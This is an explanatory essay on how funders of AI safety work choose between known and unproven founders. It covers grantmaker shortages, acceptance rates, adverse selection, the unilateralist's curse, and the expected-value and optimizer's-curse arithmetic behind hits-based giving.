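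Donors add to this pressure. Michelle Hutchinson, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, said that wanting most donors to be able to make some sense of every grant made her less willing to fund speculative projects than she would have been with her own money. A colleague thought such projects could go to a private donor instead. *Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay on charitable giving, argues that donors dislike admitting mistakes or letting down a favourite charity, so they keep funding failed projects, which leaves less money for new ones.

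Committees can reject unusual proposals even if no member is especially cautious. At the ARM Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. If the threshold is 2.5, a familiar plan from a known group that scores 3, 3 and 2 is funded, because its average is 2.67. A strange plan from an unknown founder that scores 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.33 and is rejected, even though one manager gave it the top score. On Manifund, a regrantor with that manager's opinion could have funded the plan alone.

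### Too few people to judge newcomers

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 if advisers and programme leaders were included. He had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but even the higher figure is small for the amount of money involved. He also estimated that Coefficient Giving's programme staff had grown only 2 to 2.5 times in the three years to the end of 2025.

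Hazell also reported that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw his team reject proposals that were plausibly above the bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He said promising ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. He did not say how many proposals this affected or how many came from first-time founders, and he was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers. But he had already left Coefficient Giving, and his account does not flatter it.

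When Muehlhauser advertised for more grantmakers that May, he expected a new one to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. His teams routinely hired fewer people than planned. When a good candidate declined, the team usually ended up with one fewer grantmaker, and millions of dollars went unspent for another year.

Those amounts leave little time for small grants. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year and, like Hazell, spends a third of them on other things, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. To move $30 million in the remaining roughly 1,070 hours, the grantmaker has to approve about $28,000 an hour. At that rate, the grantmaker can spend only seven hours on a $200,000 pre-seed grant, but nearly nine weeks on a $10 million renewal. Yet the pre-seed grant may well need more investigation, because the founder is a stranger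 and her plan is vague.

A grantmaker with limited time will favor applicants with track records even without any dislike of risk. Suppose 30 proposals come from people with a track record and 30 from strangers, and half of each group deserve funding. Evaluating someone with a track record takes 10 hours, because the grantmaker can read their past work and call their old colleagues, while evaluating a stranger takes 40. A grantmaker who has 400 hours and wants to find as many good projects as possible will start with the 30 known applicants. Evaluating them takes 300 hours and leads to 15 grants. The remaining 100 hours are enough to evaluate two strangers, one of whom gets a grant. The grantmaker has then funded 50 percent of the known applicants and about 3 percent of the strangers, even though the two groups were equally good.

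A second grantmaker with another 400 hours would let the funder examine proposals from 12 strangers and fund 6, a large increase, while known applicants would still receive 15 grants. If staffing is the main problem, extra grantmakers should help newcomers most, provided they spend their time on newcomers' proposals.

Real grantmakers seem to take similar shortcuts. *EA is vetting-constrained* quotes a funder that rejected a start-up after interviewing it. The funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and therefore relied more on "the strength and quality of references". 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) describes a grantmaker who looked for the quickest reason to reject a proposal, so that he could concentrate on the strongest ones and not keep the other applicants waiting. A founder's lack of a track record may be one such reason.

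Funders also lose founders by deciding slowly. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organization. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower or smaller. These two had good alternatives because of their records. Unproven founders may be more willing to wait, but busy grantmakers also have less reason to prioritize them.

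Hiring more staff will not necessarily get more attention for founders whom funders don't know. Muehlhauser expected most of his team's added staff time to go to strategy and to recruiting founders for projects the team had chosen. To make room for this work, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals, which founders without connections could have used. Headhunting can still reach newcomers. Muehlhauser said much of its success had come from finding people outside his team's immediate networks, and that more time spent searching produces more founders.

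### Whether grantmakers are really the limit

The writer Scott Alexander, who has advised SFF, was not convinced by Muehlhauser's appeal. He could name five established organizations, including MATS and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and he asked why money should go unspent while they had room to grow. SFF hires people part-time for a month or two and directs millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it does harm, SFF should stop.

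Muehlhauser replied that SFF's recommenders respond to applications, whereas the people he wanted to hire would spend most of their time creating organizations, which is much slower. He also knew things about some SFF grantees that made him doubt them. Both points are reasonable, though lack of time may explain why Coefficient Giving has not created more organizations but not why it couldn't use part-time reviewers to read more proposals from strangers.

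Another commenter calculated that with about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker has 28 people to look after, or about three organizations of average size, which doesn't sound overwhelming. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could be working in the field if they had funding. That is a better measure in principle, but nobody knows the number, and any estimate depends on how many able founders one believes are waiting for funding.

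The shortage of grantmakers is also partly due to caution. When Alexander asked why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who apply, Hazell replied that a grantmaker gets influence over large sums, and that a busy manager can't easily check each judgement. Funders are therefore slow to hire and to give new staff full authority. Hazell said that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. Muehlhauser disagreed that recruits need long experience. He had hired several people straight from university or graduate school, and they had moved large sums within 18 months, but his team needed more managers before it could take on many others. Funders have to trust young grantmakers, as they do young founders, before those people have a record.

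Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that a shortage of evaluators' time is not the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field was worse at noticing important ideas that others underrate. Full-time grantmakers rarely know one area deeply enough to back an overlooked idea with conviction, so his fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organizations. He also found that the unusual grants he liked best, including some to individuals and companies, often created legal or reputational risk for the charity that housed the fund. Over time this limited what he was willing to consider, and a larger staff would not have changed that.

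### What acceptance rates can tell us

The Long-Term Future Fund published acceptance rates for several years. Bergal gave figures for 2020 and for the year to March 2023, and Zhang and colleagues gave figures for the period after that. The rates cover all the fund's grants, many of them to individuals who wanted to study or do research, so they don't measure how often it accepted applications from founders.

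| Period | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |

The acceptance rate depends heavily on which applications count. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 37.4 percent for January 2022 to April 2023, or 50 percent without "desk rejections", the applications that managers dismiss without a full evaluation. For the last period in the table, the rate without desk rejections was 23.7 percent. An advertisement that attracts hundreds of irrelevant applications lowers the rate that includes desk rejections, even if the fund treats serious applicants exactly as before.

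Overwork did not obviously lead to more refusals. Applications rose fourfold between 2020 and 2022–23, and Bergal said the managers, most of whom worked 3 to 10 hours a week, struggled to keep up. Yet the acceptance rate almost doubled. The strain appeared in delays instead. The median response took 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, but the average over the fund's whole history had reached 54 days because some applicants waited a very long time.

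Lack of money was a large part of the reason the rate later fell. After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its bar because it had less money to give. Its managers calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives examples of projects the fund would support at different levels of donations, so whether a proposal passed could depend on how much the fund raised. Late that year, the fund described promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. Caution and a shortage of grantmakers do not explain such refusals, which matter here because unknown founders depend mostly on small funds like this one.

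A low acceptance rate can even go with a low bar. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the exchange's founder, accepted something like 4 percent of applications in 2022 because it received so many. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund thought the FTX fund's bar was, if anything, substantially lower than his own fund's in 2023. At MATS, the acceptance rate for trainees fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Kidd presented the fall alongside evidence that trainees had become technically stronger. Habryka replied that a falling rate would also fit his view that more people were learning to game the selection while its quality declined.

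Reasons for refusal would be more useful than rates. In a comment on *EA is vetting-constrained*, a reader asked grantmakers to divide their applications into those that were clearly good enough, those that clearly weren't, and those they lacked the time or expertise to judge. If funders are short of staff, the last group should be large. If they are too cautious, it could be small, and many able founders would be among the clear refusals. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported effective altruism community projects, replied that the fund had accepted about a quarter of its applications and confidently refused about half. The rest were borderline, and when the manager investigated them further, the first impression usually held. But this fund received only about 12 applications a round, so its managers had time to investigate the borderline ones.

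## The view that funders are right to be careful

People who defend caution think a bad safety organization can leave the world worse off than if nobody had founded it. They also think funders who relax their standards will attract people whose main talent is getting grants. Hobbhahn, by contrast, thought the field would lose little if a new organization collapsed, because its staff could take their experience elsewhere.

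### Harm beyond the lost money

Funding an AI safety organization carries downside risk, the chance that a project does harm rather than merely achieving nothing. An investor in a failing software company, by contrast, can lose only the money invested. A safety organization's research may make AI systems more capable, which speeds up the work it was supposed to make safe. Its public campaign may be so shrill that officials stop listening to more careful groups. It may also discourage better organizations from starting. If a weak auditor of AI companies already exists, funders may think the gap is filled, and a better founder may choose another problem.

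*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymized proposals that funders rejected, mostly from Linch's work at the Long-Term Future Fund. One had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but the fund managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Another was for a project in a sensitive field, and a different funder seriously doubted the project leader's competence. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the post, added the example of someone who does outreach but is combative and unconvincing.

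A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* concluded that founders in this field should be averse to risk. Venture capitalists like daring founders because they can lose only what they invest in each company, while the possible gain is unlimited, so a diversified portfolio of risky investments can be profitable. In AI safety, the reader argued, the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit, and diversification alone doesn't make a portfolio worth funding. If that is right, the sceptical, risk-averse temperament that Kidd saw as an obstacle to founding is partly a qualification for it.

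Kidd replied that serious harm is hard to cause, because companies across the economy already push so hard to make AI more capable that one small organization adds little. He allowed for exceptions, such as a new AI developer the size of Mistral or a toxic advocacy group. Among start-ups that make material for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model improves by trial and error on practice tasks, he knew of only two harmful ones that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras. He compared these with about 150 organizations that promote safety. He was sure that other harmful start-ups existed.

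Kidd's count doesn't settle the matter, because a few very harmful organizations could outweigh many useful ones. Habryka thinks the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI belong in the count. If they do, and if their companies have made AI more dangerous, then two of the few harmful cases are enormous. Habryka also pointed out that selling practice tasks to AI companies had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more start-ups selling them would appear within a year or two.

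Kidd's point about the wider economy is a good answer to the fear that a small group will speed up AI, but a poor one to the fear that it will damage the field's reputation, because even five people can embarrass everyone who works on the same cause. Small programmes can also have unwanted effects. Another commenter helped recruit people into AI safety at workshops between 2018 and 2020. Their clearest effect on any participant was that someone who had shown little interest in AI safety quit an unrelated job and joined OpenAI to make its models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

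People in the field often disagree about whether a project is harmful. Habryka suspected that start-ups selling safety-related practice tasks make things worse, though he wasn't confident. Another commenter thought they probably help, because the tasks can teach models to lie less and act less recklessly. A funder who rejects such a project as dangerous is taking a side in a dispute about AI as well as judging the founder.

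Harm is probably not the usual reason funders reject a project. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy once wrote that a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though far from all, seemed harmful in expectation. Linch, who had chosen examples partly because they involved downside risk, wrote that most rejected projects just weren't promising enough to justify the money. Austin Chen of Manifund, replying to Kaufman, agreed that harm matters but thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. If so, a bold funder would do more good than harm overall.

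The argument from harm applies more to certain kinds of project than to certain kinds of founder. It gives funders a reason to scrutinize public campaigns, research that could make AI more capable, and any organization that would be the only one of its kind. An experienced founder may do more damage in these areas, because she can expand an organization faster. But the argument gives funders little reason to refuse a newcomer who wants six months to build a database of AI incidents. Rules that cover a whole category are also a blunt way to prevent harm. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen, Habryka complained that SFF had blocked Speculation Grants to all advocacy organizations. By his rough estimate, this delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups, and he called the fund too risk-averse.

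### Applicants who learn what funders want

Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry that fast growth would lower the field's quality, because funders and advanced training programmes could enforce high standards if outreach attracted weak people. Habryka replied that they couldn't, because many of the people they turn away think they deserve the field's money and start working against the selection process. These people learn to imitate whatever funders look for, he argued, which makes almost every sign of talent less reliable. In the worst case, organized groups try to corrupt the field's judgement to get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades.

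Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the wrong people because whoever makes it can't tell them from the right ones. Habryka's essay *Paranoia* explains it with the standard example, a market for lemons, in which sellers know which used cars are defective ("lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 and a lemon $4,000, and half the cars on sale are lemons. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the share of lemons rises, offers fall further, and eventually only lemons are for sale.

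A funder that can't tell sincere founders from imitators may respond with smaller grants, longer forms and more interviews. Able people with good jobs then stop applying, while people skilled at filling in forms keep applying. A reputation for refusing newcomers can start the same spiral, but here the cause is the imitators rather than the funder's prejudice.

A car buyer can normally avoid being cheated by paying a mechanic to inspect the car, but Habryka wrote that this fails when the dishonest salesman also owns the inspection business. In grantmaking, referees and training programmes do much of the inspecting. If imitators can get into a respected fellowship, having attended it is no longer strong evidence about an applicant. *Paranoia* describes one common response, ignoring sources of information that an opponent might have corrupted. A funder does something similar when it closes its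 open call and considers only people its staff already know. This may be sensible, but it shuts out honest strangers as well as impostors.

It is harder to tell how common the impostors are. In 2022, when funding was plentiful, *The vultures are circling* repeated hearsay about people boasting that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, wrote that grifters exist but were far less of a problem than he had expected, and that the vast majority of people he dealt with were relatively honest. He would not have noticed the most skilful grifters, and a funder with high standards may deter others, so his experience doesn't show what would happen if funders relaxed their standards.

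### The dispute over MATS

Habryka and Kidd argued about this with Kidd's programme, MATS, as their example. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standards with every cohort for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them. Habryka was astonished, as he thought the quality of the typical participant had fallen for several cohorts. He claimed that half of participants finished the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

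Kidd answered that the programme's acceptance rate had fallen, reaching 4.3 percent by summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. MATS had also accepted every mentor applicant in 2022 but only 27 percent for the winter 2026 programme. Scores on a standard coding test, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. Habryka replied that more gaming would also lower the acceptance rate, so only a rising rate would have counted against his view. Kidd said he had never meant the rate as proof by itself.

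Habryka was right about the rate, as a made-up example shows. A programme with 90 places receives applications from 100 serious people and 100 pretenders. On paper, 80 of the serious people and 10 of the pretenders look good, and it admits them all, so its acceptance rate is 45 percent. A few years later, 300 more pretenders apply, and 40 percent of all pretenders have learned to look good. Now 80 serious people and 160 pretenders look equally promising. If the programme picks 90 of them at random, its acceptance rate is 18 percent and about 30 of those admitted are serious. If the 300 extra applicants had instead been serious people of the original standard, and the pretenders had not learned to look good, the acceptance rate would still be 18 percent, but about 87 of the 90 would be serious.

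Mentors' ratings are better evidence, and Habryka called them the most interesting of Kidd's measures. He suspected that the ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted only technical skill, and asked whether Kidd could show the ratings each mentor had given over time. Kidd didn't have those charts ready. He accepted that the programme had moved from theory towards experiments, and thought it was good that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy.

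The two men were therefore partly judging different things, since participants could become better engineers while understanding less about why the work matters. A person who had attended the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly. They had met some people in the later cohort with no particular concern about existential risk, but thought most were very concerned. Another commenter thought the change could have happened without any gaming, because the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and later cohorts had to recruit from a wider public once those people had attended.

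The exchange concerns trainees, whom MATS chooses partly by testing skills that a computer can score. Founders are harder to test, so Habryka's worry is more serious for them, especially if they are unproven. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wrote that the most valuable new projects often come from untested people in areas funders know little about, where funders are easiest to fool. The commenter suggested asking for "proof of novel work", such as a detailed analysis of the problem or a useful side project that nobody else had done. Applicants can't easily fake such work by repeating the right phrases. It takes time, but much less than building an organization.

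Habryka also argued, in *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, that a community's fiercest enemies tend to be former members who had invested a great deal before being asked to leave. He was writing about forums and offices, but a funder could make enemies in the same way if it pays many founders it has doubts about for a year and then drops most of them. Commenters doubted that anyone can reliably spot bad fits early. One guessed that among people who avoid posting obvious rubbish, at least 20 fit in for every one who becomes an enemy.

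### Leaders without a market to correct them

Habryka argued that because safety organizations aren't corrected by a market, they depend far more than companies do on a leader who understands the problem and can tell when the work has gone wrong. If funders just encourage young people to start something in "AI safety", he expected the usual result to be a company selling practice tasks to the big AI developers. Another commenter wrote that the main feedback for safety nonprofits comes from funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. An organization can do well on all three without reducing the danger.

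Habryka has said repeatedly that he wants more organizations. He is most excited about founders with good strategic judgement, and thinks they should develop and demonstrate it by writing publicly, or at least by working for a substantial time under someone who has done so. He applies the same standard to incubators, which help people find co-founders and initial funding. He told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting an incubator, usually because they had never done valuable work in the field they wanted to serve.

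Kidd agreed that founders should develop their ideas thoroughly, and he welcomed more public pitches. But he didn't think this had to mean original research or forum posts, though he thought founders of research organizations often should lead papers. Another reader asked how to identify good strategic judgement, since the criterion seemed fuzzy. This is a serious difficulty because experts disagree about which strategies make sense, so a funder may reward founders who share its views.

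Even so, some newcomers would find Habryka's standard easier to meet than the usual demand for a track record. A 23-year-old engineer who has only written some clever blog posts could meet it. A manager who has run a department of sixty people but never thought hard about AI would need to team up with someone who has. One commenter, who generally advises people to get experience in the field before founding an organization, was happy with such partnerships but struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

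### When the most optimistic funder decides

A founder rejected by one funder can ask another. This protects good projects from one grantmaker's mistake, but it also gives bad projects more chances. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any member of a group can go ahead alone with something that affects everyone. Even if every member is unbiased and wants only the common good, the group will act too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides.

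Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, and each funder's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A funder that approves any project it estimates to be worth more than zero will approve this one 15.9 percent of the time. If N funders judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − 0.159)^N. The table compares this chance with that for a good project whose true value is +1.

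| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 13 | 89% | almost 100% |

Bostrom and his co-authors showed that funders can reduce the problem without talking to one another if each demands a margin of safety. Under their assumptions about how common good and bad projects are, four funders should each approve a project only if it seems to be worth at least 1, rather than just above 0. In the example, the harmful project's chance of getting money falls from 50 to about 9 percent, while the good project's falls only from 99.9 to about 94 percent. The margin does little harm to the good founder here because she still has four chances. But if only one funder seriously considers her and it demands the same margin, her chance is 50 percent.

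Funders can also ask each other about a project. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises new grantmakers that if others could have funded a project and didn't, they may know something bad about it, and that asking them is often enough. Linch reported that several donors had funded projects without asking because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them anyway, when in several cases it had already said no. Chen said that Manifund had checked with other funders on only 2 of about 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them, and thought that for small grants the delay often isn't worth it.

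Private warnings can harm the person they concern, who may never hear them and so can't answer. Linch once looked into some worrying signs in an applicant's history, then found that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true. If the two funders had talked first, a false alarm might have stopped the project. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database that adds signals of trust to a list of funding opportunities. Such a database would at least let founders see some of what funders see.

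Too much deference produces the opposite error. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. If each of four funders has a veto, the good project in the example gets funded only half the time. Letting one funder decide removes both problems but leaves the field unprotected from that funder's mistakes.

AI safety has something closer to one decisive funder than to thirteen equal ones. If Coefficient Giving wrongly rejects a founder who needs several million dollars, few other funders can correct the error. The largest funder is also not always the safest judge, since it made the early grant to OpenAI that Hobbhahn counted as a disappointment. Critics have also complained that influential people use the unilateralist's curse as an excuse to keep control of decisions.

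Bostrom and colleagues considered a related objection, that much of human progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They replied that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the others. But they accepted that if other forces already hold people back too much, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Whether independent funders help or harm AI safety therefore depends partly on whether the main funders are already too cautious.

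The curse is most worrying for projects that do irreversible harm, such as publishing dangerous information or starting a campaign that turns a government against the whole subject. It matters much less if the worst outcome is waste. If an unproven founder spends $20,000 on a tool for detecting dangerous AI behaviour and it doesn't work, the funder has usually lost only the $20,000. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends care wherever a project might do large harm, but argues that overstretched grantmakers should otherwise be willing to fund projects without a serious investigation.

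## Hits-based giving and the arithmetic of backing unproven founders

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will do enough good to justify the total spending. When an unproven founder fails without doing damage, the funder loses the grant and some staff time. Whether the grant was sensible depends on how often such founders succeed and how much good the successes do.

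### Karnofsky's case for accepting failure

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving that he was open to projects more than 90 percent likely to fail, provided their expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, though he didn't value risk for its own sake.

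Karnofsky drew his evidence from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy biologist and campaigner, funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill when governments would not. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, report that the work began with a $40,000 cheque. Karnofsky's third example was a group of conservative donors who spent heavily on changing the American legal profession, though they could not predict the result. He said he chose the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

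Such stories show that hits happen, but not how many failures there are for each one. In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky told his audience he was sure there had been lots of failures for every success of this kind. He also described making ten bets and being content if nine had no impact.

Much of the essay is about habits that make sense elsewhere but would rule out the biggest hits. Karnofsky advised against demanding strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, because an idea with all three usually already has funding. He thought funders should be willing to take controversial positions and to look overconfident. He also thought they shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff would then avoid good grants that are hard to explain. The EA Infrastructure Fund manager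 who wanted most donors to be able to make some sense of every grant had accepted that the fund would pass up some good grants for this reason.

Instead of these habits, Karnofsky recommended choosing problems that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on, and imagining the best and worst plausible results of each grant. He thought funders should know a field deeply or trust somebody who does. He wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but rarely extraordinary. He also advised funders to ask why others have left an opportunity alone, and to give strong leaders money with few conditions. To protect unusual choices, Open Philanthropy divided each programme officer's spending into three parts. About half had to convince Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, and another 40 percent had to seem like it might convince them if they knew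 more. The officer could spend the last 10 percent on grants that made no sense to either of them.

This advice helps unproven ideas more than unproven people. Karnofsky's ideal grant began with a trusted staff member who was excited about a particular person's unusual approach, so an able stranger could benefit only after winning over someone at the funder. Karnofsky warned against paying "unremarkable people" to carry out plans that the funder liked. He also declined to exclude his friends from advising him or seeking grants, because they included the people whose judgement he valued most.

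The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, sets a higher bar for founders. It still accepts failure but adds that the funder looks for people with "strong track records", because past performance predicts future results. Coefficient Giving calls this one of its most consistent findings, though it gives no figures. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. A funder can therefore believe in hits-based giving and still reject most unproven founders.

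### How likely success has to be

The reasoning fits into a short formula. Suppose a grant costs *c*, and the funder's best alternative does *r* dollars' worth of good for each dollar spent. The project has a chance *p* of success, which would be worth *V*, and a chance *q* of doing harm worth *H*. On average the grant does *pV* − *qH* of good, while the same money would do *cr* elsewhere. The grant is therefore worth making when

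*p* > (*c* × *r* + *q* × *H*) / *V*

In an invented example, a founder asks for $300,000, and the funder's best alternative does $2 of good per dollar. The project would do $40 million of good if it succeeded, and it has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 million of harm. To be worthwhile, the grant's expected benefit must exceed $800,000, which is the $600,000 of good the money would do elsewhere plus $200,000 of expected harm. The funder should therefore make the grant if the chance of success is above 2 percent, or 1 in 50, even if failure is almost certain.

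The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one figure and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Possible harm is $20 million | 6.5% |
| Success is worth $20 million | 4% |
| Success is worth $4 million | 20% |
| Best alternative does $10 of good per dollar | 8% |
| Grant costs $5 million | 25.5% |

Allowing for severe harm more than triples the chance of success needed to justify a grant, and a small payoff raises it even more. A useful but ordinary organization worth $4 million needs a one-in-five chance, so a low chance of success is acceptable only for projects that could become very valuable. The same founder can be a good bet for $0.3 million and a bad one for $5 million, which is a sound reason to ask for more proof before a seed grant than before a pre-seed grant.

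Funders can easily overstate *V*. A first grant rarely pays for the whole success, because the organization will need more money later. If it later uses $10 million that could have done $20 million of good elsewhere, the success in the example is worth only $20 million, and the chance needed doubles to 4 percent. *V* should also exclude any good that would have happened without the grant. Karnofsky warned that when a project suits another funder, paying for it may only get it funded a little sooner.

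Suppose judging a stranger also takes 40 hours of a grantmaker's time, and each hour would otherwise do $20,000 of good. That adds $0.8 million to the $0.8 million already counted, and the chance needed is again 4 percent. This is a serious burden in practice, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the extra work of creating new grantees can bring greater benefits later. He said many of the funder's best grants came about only because staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organization, and these grants ended up far above the funder's bar.

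The $160 million that Coefficient Giving gave Resolution would pay for 533 grants of $300,000. At 40 hours each, evaluating them would take more than 21,000 hours, or about 20 years of one grantmaker's time if they spend about 1,070 hours a year on grants. Evaluating rejected applicants would take additional time, and the funder would need to find 533 founders worth backing. A funder could accept Karnofsky's whole argument and still prefer the single large grant to a known leader, because it doesn't have enough grantmakers to make hundreds of small ones.

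The formula also leaves out the value of what the funder learns. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund were the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of such public communication. According to the ARM Fund, they made the grant partly to find out whether such videos could work. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of people. A grant whose chance of success is slightly below break-even can still be worth making if its result will guide much larger sums.

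### Estimates that come out too high

This arithmetic depends on guesses about *p* and *V*, and funders pick the projects with the highest guesses. Some guesses are high because the project is good, and others because the grantmaker overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagined three options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates that are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 (*Optimizer's curse*), so whoever picks the best-looking option will, on average, be disappointed. With 100 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5.

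The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in 2007 when they corrected some of their figures. The curse is probably strong for grantmakers choosing among new AI safety organizations, because they see many proposals, know little about each, and must estimate the chance of something that has rarely happened.

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy they called "disciplined skepticism". The funder starts from what similar projects are usually worth and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate, moving less when the estimate is noisier. This works against strangers, as another invented example shows. Suppose projects do $1 of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of $1 in their true values, and the bar for funding is $2. A grantmaker estimates that a known founder's project and a stranger's project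 would each do $4 of good per dollar. Her errors have a standard deviation of $0.50 for the known founder and $2 for the stranger.

If both the values and the errors follow a bell curve, she should move her estimate for the known founder 1 / (1 + 0.5²), or 80 percent, of the way from 1 to 4, to 3.4. She should move her estimate for the stranger only 1 / (1 + 2²), or 20 percent, of the way, to 1.6. She funds the first and refuses the second, even though the proposals looked equally good and she isn't averse to risk. A preference for track records can therefore be statistically correct even when applicants experience it as prejudice.

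But the same calculation gives sceptical funders a reason to find out more about promising strangers. If a few more interviews or a small trial cut the error from 2 to 1, and the estimate stayed at 4, the grantmaker should move halfway to that estimate and arrive at 2.5, which is above the bar. The bell curve is also a questionable assumption here, because it makes enormous successes almost impossible, and hits-based giving depends on them. If a few projects really are hundreds of times better than average, funders should trust a very high estimate more than they would in this example.

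A funder can also check how much she could overestimate a founder's chance of success before the grant became a mistake. In the earlier example, the break-even chance was 2 percent. If she believes the founder has a 10 percent chance, she could be overestimating fivefold and the grant would still break even. If the project could cause $20 million in harm, an overestimate of little more than half would make the grant a mistake. The optimizer's curse is therefore a much better argument against risky campaigns than against cheap, harmless experiments.

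### A portfolio with no hits

A funder can estimate the odds correctly and still back no successful projects. If each of Karnofsky's ten bets has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, it is 82 percent. To be 95 percent sure of at least one hit, a funder needs 29 grants at a 10 percent chance each, or 149 at 2 percent. At $0.3 million per grant, that would cost $8.7 million or about $45 million, respectively.

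Coefficient Giving could spend $45 million this way out of a budget of more than $1 billion without much strain. A fund with $1 million could make only three such grants, and even if each had a 10 percent chance of being a hit, the fund would have a 73 percent chance of getting none. Its grants can still make sense, because the total that all funders achieve is what matters for AI safety, and twenty small funds that make three grants each have a reasonable portfolio between them. But each small fund has its own donors, who may leave after three failures. The funds' grants may also fail together, for example if they all depend on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop.

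A funder learns little from a short run of failures. Ten in a row are only 2.3 times as likely if each grant has a 2 percent chance of success than if each has a 10 percent chance, so a grantmaker who thought she was picking well has little reason to change her mind. After 50 straight failures the ratio is about 70, which is a good reason to reconsider. Few people who choose AI safety founders have made 50 comparable grants and waited long enough to see the results.

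### Recognizing a hit

The calculations above assume that funders can tell success from failure. In some kinds of philanthropy this is fairly easy. Coefficient Giving also supports organizations that raise money for effective charities, and its *Going Bigger* reports that ten of them moved about $14 million in total. The funder can start from that figure, though it still has to adjust for what donors would have given anyway.

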